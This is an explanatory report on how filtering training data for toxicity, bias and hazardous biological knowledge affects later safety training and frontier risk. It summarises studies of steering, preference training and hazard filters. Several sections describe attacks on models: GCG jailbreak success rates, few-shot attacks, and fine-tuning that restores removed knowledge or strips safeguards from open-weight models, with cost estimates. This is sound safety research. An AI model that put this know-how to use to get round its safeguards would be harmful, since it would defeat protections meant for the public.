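# Trade-offs between cleaning training data for bias and toxicity and reducing frontier AI risks

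## What the two kinds of work are and where they could conflict

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of writing, called its training corpus. Much of that writing comes from the web and includes slurs, abuse and pornography, as well as some scientific papers with details that could help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore delete or rebalance part of the corpus before training. Some of this cleaning is meant to make a model less abusive and less unfair to particular groups of people. Other cleaning is meant to reduce frontier risk, which is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, chiefly through help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or through loss of human control over the models.

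The two efforts use the same training data and shape the same model, and the same company usually pays for both. Cleaning data for one purpose might set back the other, or the two might hardly affect each other. This may well vary by filter, so a developer, auditor or regulator who wants to know has to examine particular filters and models.

### From web page to model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the making of a model as a series of stages. In the first, data workers collect text, remove duplicates and convert the rest to a standard format. They also filter the text to reduce harmful content, improve the representation of different topics and sources, and exclude examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

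In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text across billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in response to the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue either a recipe or a racist rant.

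In post-training, developers shape how the base model behaves by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for outputs that human raters prefer, and training it to refuse certain requests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, point out that fewer and fewer base models are used without post-training. A filter may therefore affect the base model differently from the model that people use, so testing only the base model can give misleading results.

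Mistakes in the corpus are expensive to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filtering did not work, and may then have to retrain from scratch.

### How a filter decides

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model, and its design is simple enough to serve as a general example. They made a word list by having another language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the pretraining documents, stayed in the corpus without further checks. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which estimates the probability that a document is of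 the unwanted kind. Someone has to choose the threshold above which documents are removed.

The classifier takes more compute per document than the word list, but it is less crude and can keep a page that only mentions pathogens in passing. In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues used only the word list and deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A toxicity filter can work the same way, with a different word list and a classifier trained on different labels.

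Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of removed documents that deserved removal, and recall is the share of documents deserving removal that the filter removed. In an invented example, one classifier filters a corpus of 1,000 documents, 50 of them hazardous, at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 40 | 120 |
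| Hazardous documents among them | 35 | 48 |
| Precision | 35/40 = 87.5% | 48/120 = 40% |
| Recall | 35/50 = 70% | 48/50 = 96% |
| Hazardous documents missed | 15 | 2 |
| Harmless documents lost | 5 | 72 |

Lowering the threshold filters out 13 more hazardous documents, but also 67 more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a developer with a poor classifier can make this trade on purpose, because even that classifier filters effectively with a low enough threshold and enough pretraining. They also cite a reason to want high recall, since a model may learn a good deal from just a few documents that the filter misses.

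If people from one group wrote most of the 72 harmless documents, the filter over-flags that group, meaning it marks the group's harmless writing as harmful at a higher rate than other people's. Someone worried about weapons can then see the filter's threshold as prudent while someone worried about bias sees it as discriminatory, and both can be right.

### The harms, and who bears them

Toxic text is hateful, abusive or sexual text, and a toxicity filter removes it from the training data. In experiments, researchers usually rely on a scoring tool to define toxicity. Li and colleagues, for instance, use the definition from Perspective API, an automated scoring service. Developers filter toxic text because a model trained on it tends to reproduce it. Filtering should protect users who would otherwise receive insults, as well as the people the output demeans, who may not be part of the conversation.

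Bias means systematic differences in how a model or a filter treats or depicts groups of people. Deleting slurs does little to reduce much of it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives examples from predictive policing, healthcare and facial recognition, where a system may replicate the biases in its training data, and from chatbots that express views unrepresentative of the wider population. Reducing bias may require adding text about groups that the web covers badly, as well as removing text. The harm falls on the people the system misjudges or misdescribes, who often had no say in its use.

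Hazardous knowledge is knowledge useful for mass-casualty weapons or similar harms, and a hazard filter tries to keep a model from acquiring it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes knowing how to assist in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The potential victims could be anyone, and most will never have used the model. Much of this knowledge also has good uses, and no filter can remove only the bad ones. Vaccine makers use virology papers, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding ability is highly valuable in legitimate work and also useful for offensive cyber operations.

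Researchers also cannot test the danger by having someone build a weapon, so studies rely on a proxy benchmark, a test of harmless knowledge or behaviour that stands in for the danger. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice biology questions that experts had judged related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Rathi and Radford used a more distant proxy, the removal of medical knowledge, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

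The other half of frontier risk is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Word lists of germs and toxins don't help with this risk, which calls for quite different changes to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared removing discussion of misbehaving AI from the corpus with adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, and found that the additions improved the model's behaviour more.

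*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* sorts all these harms by whether the danger comes from a system that is very good at something or from one that does its job badly. Help with weapons and loss of control fall under "misdirected competence", and replicated bias falls under "incompetence". The division is useful but a little too neat, because toxicity can also come from competence, as when a model writes fluent, well-aimed abuse on request.

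### What a model tends to do, what it can do, and who holds the weights

Later results depend on the difference between a capability and a propensity. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a programming model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. Producing insults is a propensity, and so is complying with a request for help with a weapon. Being able to give useful help with the weapon is a capability. A model can have either without the other. It may know every slur but never use one, or comply with a poisoner's request but know too little chemistry to help.

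O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for removing precise knowledge than for removing general tendencies. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a bad request, so removing the rudest documents may not remove the tendency. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of the corpus that a filter can find and remove. They offer this explanation as speculation, after the fact, to reconcile their results with other people's, and it still needs a direct test.

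The other distinction is who can alter the model after release. With closed weights, the developer keeps the model on servers it controls, where it can screen requests and responses and ban users. With open weights, anyone can download the model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Such training can easily remove safeguards added in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards of this kind. Tamper resistance is how much further training it takes to restore a removed capability.

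*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises assessors to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through further training, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed model. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so this advice matters for more than a few hobbyist models. The trade-off can therefore be quite different for two copies of the same model. Refusal training may be adequate while the company also monitors requests, but it may be close to worthless once a stranger has the weights. For a model whose weights are released, it is therefore worth losing more harmless documents to the hazard filter.

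### Four places where the aims could collide

The two kinds of work conflict most directly when one removes documents that the other added. Suppose a team working on bias adds a forum to the corpus because its users write in a language that is rare on the web. Many of the threads discuss a local disease outbreak. The hazard filter's word list flags them, and its classifier has seen too little text in that language to judge them reliably, so the filter deletes what the bias team added. Deleting whole documents makes such losses worse. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work on data cleaning in which the unwanted passages were often in otherwise benign documents, so removing those documents also removed much useful text.

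The two goals can also conflict within a single model, when a change made for one affects the other. Li and colleagues trained small models on clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a web forum with very little moderation, and found that more toxic training data, up to a point, made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. If refusal of dangerous requests works the same way, a thorough toxicity filter could make a model more polite before post-training but less safe after it. That is a large assumption, because the finding concerns toxic output and is not direct evidence about weapons.

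Both efforts draw on the same budget. Filtering probably takes too little computing time to strain it. The full filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training. Expert labour costs more. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the family of expert-written datasets and tests they relied on. Money spent on virologists cannot also pay native speakers to check a toxicity filter for mistakes about their dialect. Still, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a large developer is more likely to run short of qualified people, or of decision-makers' time, than of cash.

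Finally, the two efforts may compete for a place on the public or legal agenda. When the United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister said it would look at risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias, and he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud among its concerns. He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through programmes including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Bias therefore lost a place on one prominent agenda, but the statement does not show whether work on it lost money or staff.

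Researchers can settle most disputes about documents and models by training two models that differ in one filter and comparing them. Disputes about budgets and agendas need other evidence, such as staffing records, grants and statutes.

### Three views, and an order of work

On one view, the two efforts compete. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that protecting against a highly competent system and protecting against one that reproduces social bias can favour conflicting design choices. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the related political charge that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer.

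Others hold that the efforts support each other. *Mind the Gap!* itself notes that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety, who have long been in dispute, both need ways to see inside opaque models and hold complex systems to account. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes further overlaps in the risks the two groups study and the remedies they propose. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds that some of the attention to one field may spill over to the other by raising interest in the whole subject.

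The remaining view is that the effect depends on which data is removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from existing studies that removing whole domains of science can build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering for toxicity or for compliance with harmful requests does not. The experiments so far fit this view best, although they used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

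No standards body appears to have published a procedure for the whole assessment, and the steps below come from separate studies. Outsiders will need the developer's help to follow them. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, how they had removed it, or how they had checked the result.

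1. List every filter in use, the harm it should prevent, the people it should protect, and whether the weights will be open.
2. Test whether the toxicity filter helps or hinders later safety training.
3. Test what the hazard filter takes out of the model, and how much further training puts it back.
4. Count whose writing each filter removes, comparing flag rates for harmless text between groups.
5. Test the whole model for toxicity, bias and misaligned behaviour together, in case a change in one moves the others.
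6. Establish which choices the law leaves open.
7. Check whether money, staff and attention for one effort come at the expense of the other.
8. Compare the possible filtering plans, and discard any plan that another equals or beats on every measure and beats on at least one.
9. Weigh the conflicts that are left, and name the evidence that would change the decision.

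## Testing what toxicity filtering does to later safety training

Most pretraining corpora are filtered for toxic text, usually crudely. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, describe the usual method as a set of simple rules that drop pages from certain web addresses or pages containing banned words. A toxicity classifier built in 2019 was still in use for newer corpora when they wrote, and they note that toxic text gets through anyway.

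Even so, filtering makes the base model's output less toxic. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They drew 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. The share was 59% for the model trained on unfiltered text, 45% after a word list had removed documents, and 36% after a classifier had removed them. The same classifier graded the output, so the 36% is probably too low. Filtering hardly changed fluency.

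Filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas, according to Li and colleagues' summary of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023). Someone who looks only at the base model therefore has to weigh less abusive output against lost ability. The more useful test is whether filtering makes the finished model easier or harder to control.

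### A fair comparison

The test needs at least two models that differ only in how much toxic text they learned from. The tester gives them the same post-training, then compares their toxicity at an equal loss of general ability. The loss must be equal because a model too damaged to write coherent text would also produce no insults.

Li and colleagues built such a series with Olmo-1B, an open design with about one billion parameters. They mixed clean text from C4, a filtered web corpus, with toxic posts from 4chan. They raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in 5-point steps and trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. Each run took under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so all twelve needed at most about 2,300 chip-hours, which a university laboratory could manage.

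Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so a model can't have done badly because 4chan data displaced better text. But the models with more toxic data also saw more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. No single series of models can vary the toxic share while holding both quantities fixed. They partly addressed this by comparing models trained on the same total amount of text on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% at a 20% share, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. They report this check for the exam but not for toxicity after post-training, and a developer repeating the test should run it for both.

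To measure toxicity, they sampled 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used Perspective API to rate the continuations from 0 to 100. Toxigen contains benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, while Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences chosen because an older model gave them toxic endings. They measured general ability with cross-entropy loss, the average penalty a model incurs for predicting the next token badly, on ordinary web text. Lower values are better for both toxicity scores and for the loss.

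### Steering, and why rare concepts may be harder to steer

Li and colleagues relied mainly on activation steering, which acts on a model while it generates text, without changing its weights. Each layer of the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic from harmless passages by their activations. The probe gives a direction in activation space that corresponds to toxicity, and steering pushes the activations in the opposite direction at every step. Li and colleagues steered at the 30 of 384 places in the network where it looked most promising, and they tested three strengths.

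The push can also disturb other things. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one. Entanglement is 0 when that direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it is on the same line as one of them. Suppose the direction for toxicity is at 60 degrees to the one for human anatomy. Their overlap is 0.5, so pushing the activations 8 units away from toxicity also pushes them 4 units away from anatomy, and the model gets worse at medical questions.

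Some overlap is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]. For three features in two dimensions, this minimum is 0.5, which three evenly spaced lines achieve.

Li and colleagues trained a toy network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, where the lower bound on entanglement is 0.43, and made some features rarer in the training data. Typical entanglement was about 0.8. The rare features were more entangled than this at first, but moved closer to the others as their share of the data grew. By analogy, toxicity would be entangled with unrelated ideas in a model trained on very little toxic text, so steering against it would do more damage.

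The evidence that this happens in Olmo-1B is weaker. Probes trained on the activations of the model with 25% toxic data identified toxic text more accurately on average than those for the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 points), and more of them were highly accurate. But probe accuracy measures how well the activations separate toxic from harmless text, not how far the toxicity direction overlaps with others, which Li and colleagues measured only in the toy network. Better detection also cannot fully explain the steering results, because the model's ability to detect toxicity kept improving up to a 25% share of toxic data, while steering worked best at 10%.

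### Results at equal loss

The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% toxic.

| Treatment | Toxigen: clean / 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean / 10% toxic | Loss: clean / 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
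| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without steering or preference training, the toxic data made the model more abusive, as expected. But with weak steering, the model trained with toxic data scored less than half as high on Toxigen as the one trained without it, at almost the same loss. The model trained with toxic data also did much better after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This result matters more in practice than the steering result because developers routinely use preference training.

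Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, lowered the Toxigen score of the model trained with toxic data from 49.50 to 37.62, only 1.65 points below the clean model's score. A gap this small, with two training runs per mixture, is weak evidence for setting a filtering policy.

The rows for medium and strong steering are harder to compare, because the same steering strength did not raise both models' loss equally. Strong steering lowered the Toxigen score of the model with toxic data to 2.63 but raised its loss to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the medium-steered model with toxic data (loss 2.85) and the strongly steered clean model (loss 2.88). The model with toxic data is still much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82), but the two score about the same on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 and 13.33). The model with toxic data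 therefore has a clear advantage under weak steering and preference training, but under heavier steering its advantage depends on the test.

Li and colleagues also picked the 10% share because it did best in these experiments, so a fresh test would probably show a somewhat smaller gain. I think this is a minor concern, because after preference training every share of toxic data from 5% to 20% gave lower scores than clean data on both tests.

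The choice of 4chan is a bigger obstacle to applying the result. Li and colleagues wanted an extreme contrast, and they say that a 25% share is exaggerated and not something to copy. A developer who relaxes an ordinary toxicity filter gets back some abuse, but also news reports about abuse, fiction, and harmless posts in dialects that the filter misreads. Nobody can infer from the 4chan series whether this mixture would help, or how much of it would be needed.

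### Does it help against deliberate attacks?

The results so far concern insults, but Li and colleagues also ran one experiment closer to frontier risk. They used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with toxic data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

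That difference of 7.5 percentage points is 92 successes against 77. If we treat the two sets of attacks as independent samples, its standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +17 points. The data are therefore compatible with a useful gain in safety, or with none. If both models faced the same 200 requests, a paired analysis might narrow the interval, while differences between training runs would widen it. Strong steering is also the setting that cost the model with toxic data the most general ability, and a damaged model may fail to comply simply because it is damaged.

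Maini and colleagues tested compliance with harmful requests more directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and scored the training documents for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. After instruction tuning that included some refusal training, all their models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

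| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The safest documents, plus rewritten versions of unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The strict filter made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, but their filter removed far more than toxic text. It scored documents for harms including fraud, hacking and disinformation, and removed even mildly doubtful ones. The five-point rise may come from losing any of these. The larger gains further down the table came from adding refusals and explanations of why the requests were harmful, which is close to training the model for the test. These gains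 are good evidence that such additions work, but weaker evidence that the model came to understand harm.

The order of the training data may matter too. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten text and refusals first appeared. Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe base model. The safest ones were trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of training, with the rewritten text and refusals added after that. A strict filter early in training thus did no lasting harm, provided the later training data covered the difficult subjects in some form.

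The model trained only on safe text also correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the additions from the start. The two studies share several authors and use the same datasets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be.

O'Brien and colleagues independently attacked two finished models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable on average to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, followed by the real request. It was slightly more resistant than the unfiltered model to fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples. Both models were fairly resistant to GCG and to attacks on their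 activations.

The filter's effect depends on the attack, so the claim that filtering makes a model harder to control is too broad. O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not extend to leading ones. They also found that circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful requests, protected the models effectively with or without the filter. The choice of toxicity filter may therefore matter less to a developer who uses circuit breaking. These findings should not be applied to hazard filters, which remove knowledge and seem to behave differently.

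### Keeping the text but changing what the model learns from it

A developer can rewrite a page instead of leaving a slur in it or deleting it, as Maini and colleagues did. In their example, a bare caption for a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong, so the model still learns that the lynching took place.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use a language model to find the toxic passages in a corpus and rewrite them while keeping the meaning. The probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL, an older model, fell from 0.42 to 0.18, and they report similar success on models with about seven billion parameters. Their corpus was a collection of hate speech written to target particular groups, so the method still needs to be tested on ordinary web pages, where abuse is rarer and harder to spot.

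Coalson and colleagues kept the toxic passages and trained the model against them. They first used influence functions, which estimate how much a piece of training data raised the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. When they deleted the most influential documents, removing half the corpus cut toxicity by only a third and made the model noticeably less fluent. They therefore scored individual tokens instead, and selected at most 2% of the corpus. They then penalized the model for predicting the selected tokens, rather than rewarding it as usual.

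The share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation fell to 6.5%, compared with 36% for the classifier filter and 43% for preference training on the unfiltered model. Adding preference training lowered the share to 4.8%, but on a second model of about the same size it raised the share slightly, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

These results weaken the case for leaving toxic text in the training data so that later training can control it. They don't contradict Li and colleagues, because the model still trains on the toxic text and learns from it, even if it learns only what to avoid. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, also rose from 18.7 to 22.2. The improvement was smaller, a fall from 56% to 23%, when the output was graded by a different classifier built to detect subtler abuse such as stereotyping.

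Coalson and colleagues argue that their models lack the internal toxic representations that ordinary models have. One of their experiments makes me doubt that this would protect an open-weight model, because someone with the weights could do the same thing. They found a direction in the activations that suppressed toxicity, and when they pushed the model the opposite way, every prompt produced at least one toxic continuation. With the unmodified model, the strongest push towards toxicity had this effect on only 69% of prompts.

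Labeling unsafe text is another way to keep it, and takes less work. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker into unsafe passages during pretraining, then had the finished model avoid continuations likely to produce the marker. Combined with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, this cut the rate of successful requests after the mathematics training to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when they introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, so the labels need to be added during pretraining.

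*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies a related idea to fine-tuning. It describes training a seven-billion-parameter model on toxic but persuasive Reddit replies, using a prompt that openly asked for a mean or harassing answer. The hope is that the model associates the abuse with the request and does not adopt it as a habit. Four of the five prompts tested lowered the harassment score relative to a comparison method.

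### Running the test on a larger model

The pretraining comparisons described here stop at 1.7 billion parameters. Coalson and colleagues also applied their penalty to a model with 12 billion, where it worked at least as well, but they were fine-tuning a model that someone else had already pretrained. Their result suggests that the penalty scales, but it doesn't show whether a toxicity filter helps or hinders the safety training of a large model.

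A developer could test how toxicity filtering affects later safety training by training four versions of a mid-sized model, with the toxic passages left in, deleted, rewritten or penalised. All four should get the refusal and preference training planned for the real product, because the effect in Li and colleagues' experiments varied so much with the method. The developer should then compare the models at equal loss, on toxic output and on harmful requests, and repeat the comparison after some fine-tuning on harmless data and under few-shot attack. Maini and colleagues' models looked equally safe until they were fine-tuned on harmless data, so a test that ended with refusal training would have missed the difference.

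A cheaper first step is to repeat the 4chan series with rewritten posts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a method for making them, which uses a language model to detoxify 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan archive and aims to keep any useful knowledge. If a 10% share of rewritten posts made a model as easy to steer as a 10% share of raw ones, developers would have no reason to keep the abuse. If only the raw posts had this effect, cleaning the corpus would conflict with controlling the model. For now, the evidence is good enough to argue against the strictest filters, but not to justify deliberately adding abuse.

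## Testing what removing hazardous knowledge does to a model

Strict toxicity filtering left some small models slightly easier to misuse. A hazard filter might have the same effect, or it might fail because the model learns the hazardous knowledge from text the filter missed. To find out, a developer has to train one model with the filter and one without, question both about the removed subject, and then try to teach the filtered model the removed knowledge. The developer can also test whether the filtered model can still learn to refuse questions on that subject.

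### The filter and the models in *Deep Ignorance*

Most later work on hazard filters builds on the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web text. The last 50 billion, used in the annealing phase, had a larger share of instructional and specialist material.

The word list of about 6,000 terms passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents. The classifier could then clear some of the remaining documents.

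The two main filtered models differ only in how much their filters used the classifier. For both, the word list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "strong" filter also removed every suspect annealing document, 9.36% of the total. The "weak" filter sent these documents to the classifier and removed only the ones it flagged, which were just over half of them, or 4.96% of the total. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with suspect documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same.

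The pipeline processed over 400 million documents, so the 8.42% it removed is about 34 million. The classifier's results on the annealing data suggest that a great many of these were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred to remove too much rather than miss hazardous text. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

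### Measuring what is missing

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a proxy benchmark of four-option questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory technique. Guessing at random gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so a model could score well above chance without knowing any virology.

They dealt with this in two ways. They discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. For this version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, corrected for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

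The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking. Their scores outside biology, including on 53 general subjects, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning, did not noticeably fall.

These results are good, but the test was modest. A model's score on factual questions is weak evidence of whether it could guide someone through laboratory work. The models were also weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions. They also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

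### Putting the knowledge back

For an open-weight model, the more demanding test is how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers related to the removed material, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards. But the attacks ended at 10,000 steps, so the experiment did not establish the point at which the filtered models would fail.

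Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly stopped circuit breaking from working, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Strict filtering for unsafe text had not given Maini and colleagues' models such protection.

The protection is cheap to undo for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip, or $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, but they expect the text to be the main obstacle, since a good collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts to assemble. The filter therefore protects better against attackers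 who lack the text than against those who lack computing power.

Filtering the training data does not protect against hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models these questions with and without the abstract. The models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

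How much this matters depends on what the model adds beyond the paper itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it. A capable model could still explain the paper or apply it to a new problem. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for closed models, because the company could keep dangerous papers in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

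### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to avoid losing whole pages, aiming to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

Labelling tokens by hand was impractical, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They chose 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended each mark to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running the autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on the resulting labels to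 use instead.

The filter can mask the loss on a medical token, so the model reads the token but isn't trained to predict it, or remove the token by replacing it with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read it either. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50% and found that, for the same drop in the model's performance on medicine, filtering tokens harmed its performance on biology less than filtering documents did.

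They express the effect as a compute slowdown. When trained with token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The slowdown also grew with model size, and a little algebra explains how that can happen. Suppose that the medical loss of an unfiltered model falls with training compute C as A·C^(−a), and that of a filtered model as B·C^(−b). Setting the two equal gives

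slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

If b is smaller than a, as Rathi and Radford found, the slowdown rises with C. If b were half of a, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

The 7,000 figure compares two ways of training from scratch, not the effort an attacker needs to undo the filter. Marosi and Antal (2026) report in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that fine-tuning on medical papers brought the filtered models level with unfiltered ones, using less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining. Token removal was still harder to undo than the alternatives. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing it took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a common method for making a finished model forget a subject, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU.

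### Larger models lose more and relearn faster

Filtering has a stronger effect on larger models, yet undoing it takes a smaller share of the original training. These trends seem contradictory, but Marosi and Antal offer an explanation for both. They withheld individual skills from models of chess, molecular notation, web text and a few other domains, usually by leaving the relevant tokens in the text but not training the model to predict them. They then compared models that were equally good at everything else.

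In chess, the skill was getting the king out of check. Let f be the share of the skill's examples that stay in training, and let τ be what the rest of the corpus teaches about the skill, as a fraction of what its own examples add. The odds that the model makes a legal escape, relative to those for a model trained on all the examples, are

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

As the chess models improved at the game in general, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.014. The formula then gives these relative odds:

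| Share of examples left in training | Weaker model (τ = 0.15) | Stronger model (τ = 0.014) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 39% | 31% |

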